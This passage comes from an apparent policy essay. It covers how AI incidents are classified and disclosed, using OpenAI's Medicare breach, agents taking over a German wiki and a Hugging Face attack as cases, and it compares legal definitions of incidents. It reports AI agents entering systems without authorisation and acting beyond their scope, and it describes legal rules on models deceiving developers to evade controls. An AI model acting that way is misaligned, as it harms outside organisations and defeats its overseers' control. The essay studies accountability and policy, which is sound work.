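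The 84 days between the breach and the email include two separate failures. Until August, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. Better monitoring would have shortened that period, and a better-behaved model would have prevented the breach. Staff then waited between 10 and 40 days to send the email, depending on when in August they found out. No change to the model would have shortened that delay. Neither "misaligned AI" nor "human error" describes both the model's unauthorised entry into the portal and the staff's delay.

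Waiting for the facts is good practice when writing a postmortem but bad practice when warning a victim, who may need to fix a vulnerability or preserve records immediately. Kwon conceded this when he told the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Medicare's operator needed a short warning in August and could have waited for the explanation. The government also had delays, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

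A blameless inquiry may still be the right way to treat the employees who handled the case. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its disclosures had been "ad hoc", so the employees may have had no rule about whom to notify or when. Reason would call that a latent condition. But it would not excuse the managers who could have written such a rule, and it does little to reassure the Australian government. Under a framework that OpenAI announced on September 16, any employee can flag a model's misbehaviour and ask for publication, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

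By then, OpenAI had found many more cases. Information Age reported that the company had notified over 100 organisations and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records.

### What the law counts as an incident

How a company classifies an incident can determine what the public learns. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company chose not to disclose this when it found out. It later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Legislators have tried to define such categories themselves, but their definitions differ.

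| Rule | What counts as an incident | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Yes, except for deception that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe |
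| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it, such as a model acting without a user's request or a serious failure of controls | No |
| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules, controls or oversight | No |

None of these definitions requires human fault. The EU's definition depends mainly on harm, although the AI system must have contributed to it. Indirect causes count, and the duty to report can arise when a causal link is only reasonably likely. A company that called its AI's involvement a coincidence, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, would therefore find it difficult to argue that it had nothing to report.

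California's definition of an incident covers both harm and model behaviour. Its rule on deception applies when a model tries to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. New York's original text was broader because a failure of controls could count as an incident regardless of who or what caused it. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the law much closer to California's, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's usual 15 days.

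The federal practices depend most directly on what the agent did. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions therefore falls outside the definition. The agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent that exploits "a weakness introduced by human error," so an event can still count if a person's mistake contributed to it. The practices also cover near misses, which aviation regulators have long collected.

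The Medicare breach would probably not qualify under the EU's or California's definition, because it caused no reported injury or serious damage and the model entered another organisation's system rather than deceiving OpenAI. Under New York's original text, it would qualify only if reading some statistics without permission showed an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would fit the definition in the federal practices if the access was "significant", but those practices are voluntary. An executive at the security company Mitiga also objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they address the organisations running agents and neglect the outsiders whom agents harm.

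Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. In September the company had also asked the US Congress for binding rules that included incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A rule based only on serious harm would miss incidents like the Medicare breach, while one based on every uninstructed action could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The OECD, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from "hazards", which could plausibly lead to an incident. A regulator could require prompt warnings about serious hazards without treating them as disasters.

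### Accidents, misuse, structure and organisations

Researchers had questioned the choice between a faulty person and a faulty machine well before these incidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most discussions divided the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. The paper added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relationships around the technology, such as competition that rewards companies for taking chances.

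Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had disabled its emergency braking. An investigator could call this an accident and look no further than the engineers' decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced that decision to competitive pressure, which better training for engineers would not remove.

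*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks include accidents caused by a weak safety culture, poor security or neglected warnings. They can arise without competition or malice, and the proposed remedies include outside audits, several layers of defence and staff who question their own assumptions. The Hugging Face attack fits both organisational risk and rogue AI, so these categories are better for finding remedies than for counting incidents.

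David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in autumn 2026, made a similar case for looking at organisations. In an essay quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that reform had to reach their culture as well as their rules. This is one insider's view, but the on-call decision in June is the sort of event he worried about. A 30-minute rule helps only if staff believe their managers want them to use it.

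The structural category points to remedies that no company can adopt alone. In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from industry-wide coordination to prevent a race to the bottom, and calls for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Blaming an employee or a model would give a government little reason to consider such coordination, because both explanations place the problem inside one company.

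### Does the description change whom people blame?

Nobody appears to have tested whether framing changes whom readers blame for an AI incident or which policies they support. An experiment could compare responses to two accurate accounts of the Hugging Face attack, one that begins with the staff who let the test continue and another that begins with the agents that knew the attack was out of scope.

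Experiments on other subjects suggest that wording could matter. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found that describing an AI system as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility for a picture. This supports the critics who think talk of rogue agents shifts responsibility away from companies, but the picture harmed no one, and people may judge a break-in differently.

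The evidence on policy is less consistent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, found that people who read about crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher enforcement than people who read about it described as a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no such effect in a series of follow-up experiments. The claims that "rogue AI" protects companies and that "human error" makes the public complacent are plausible, but neither has direct experimental support.
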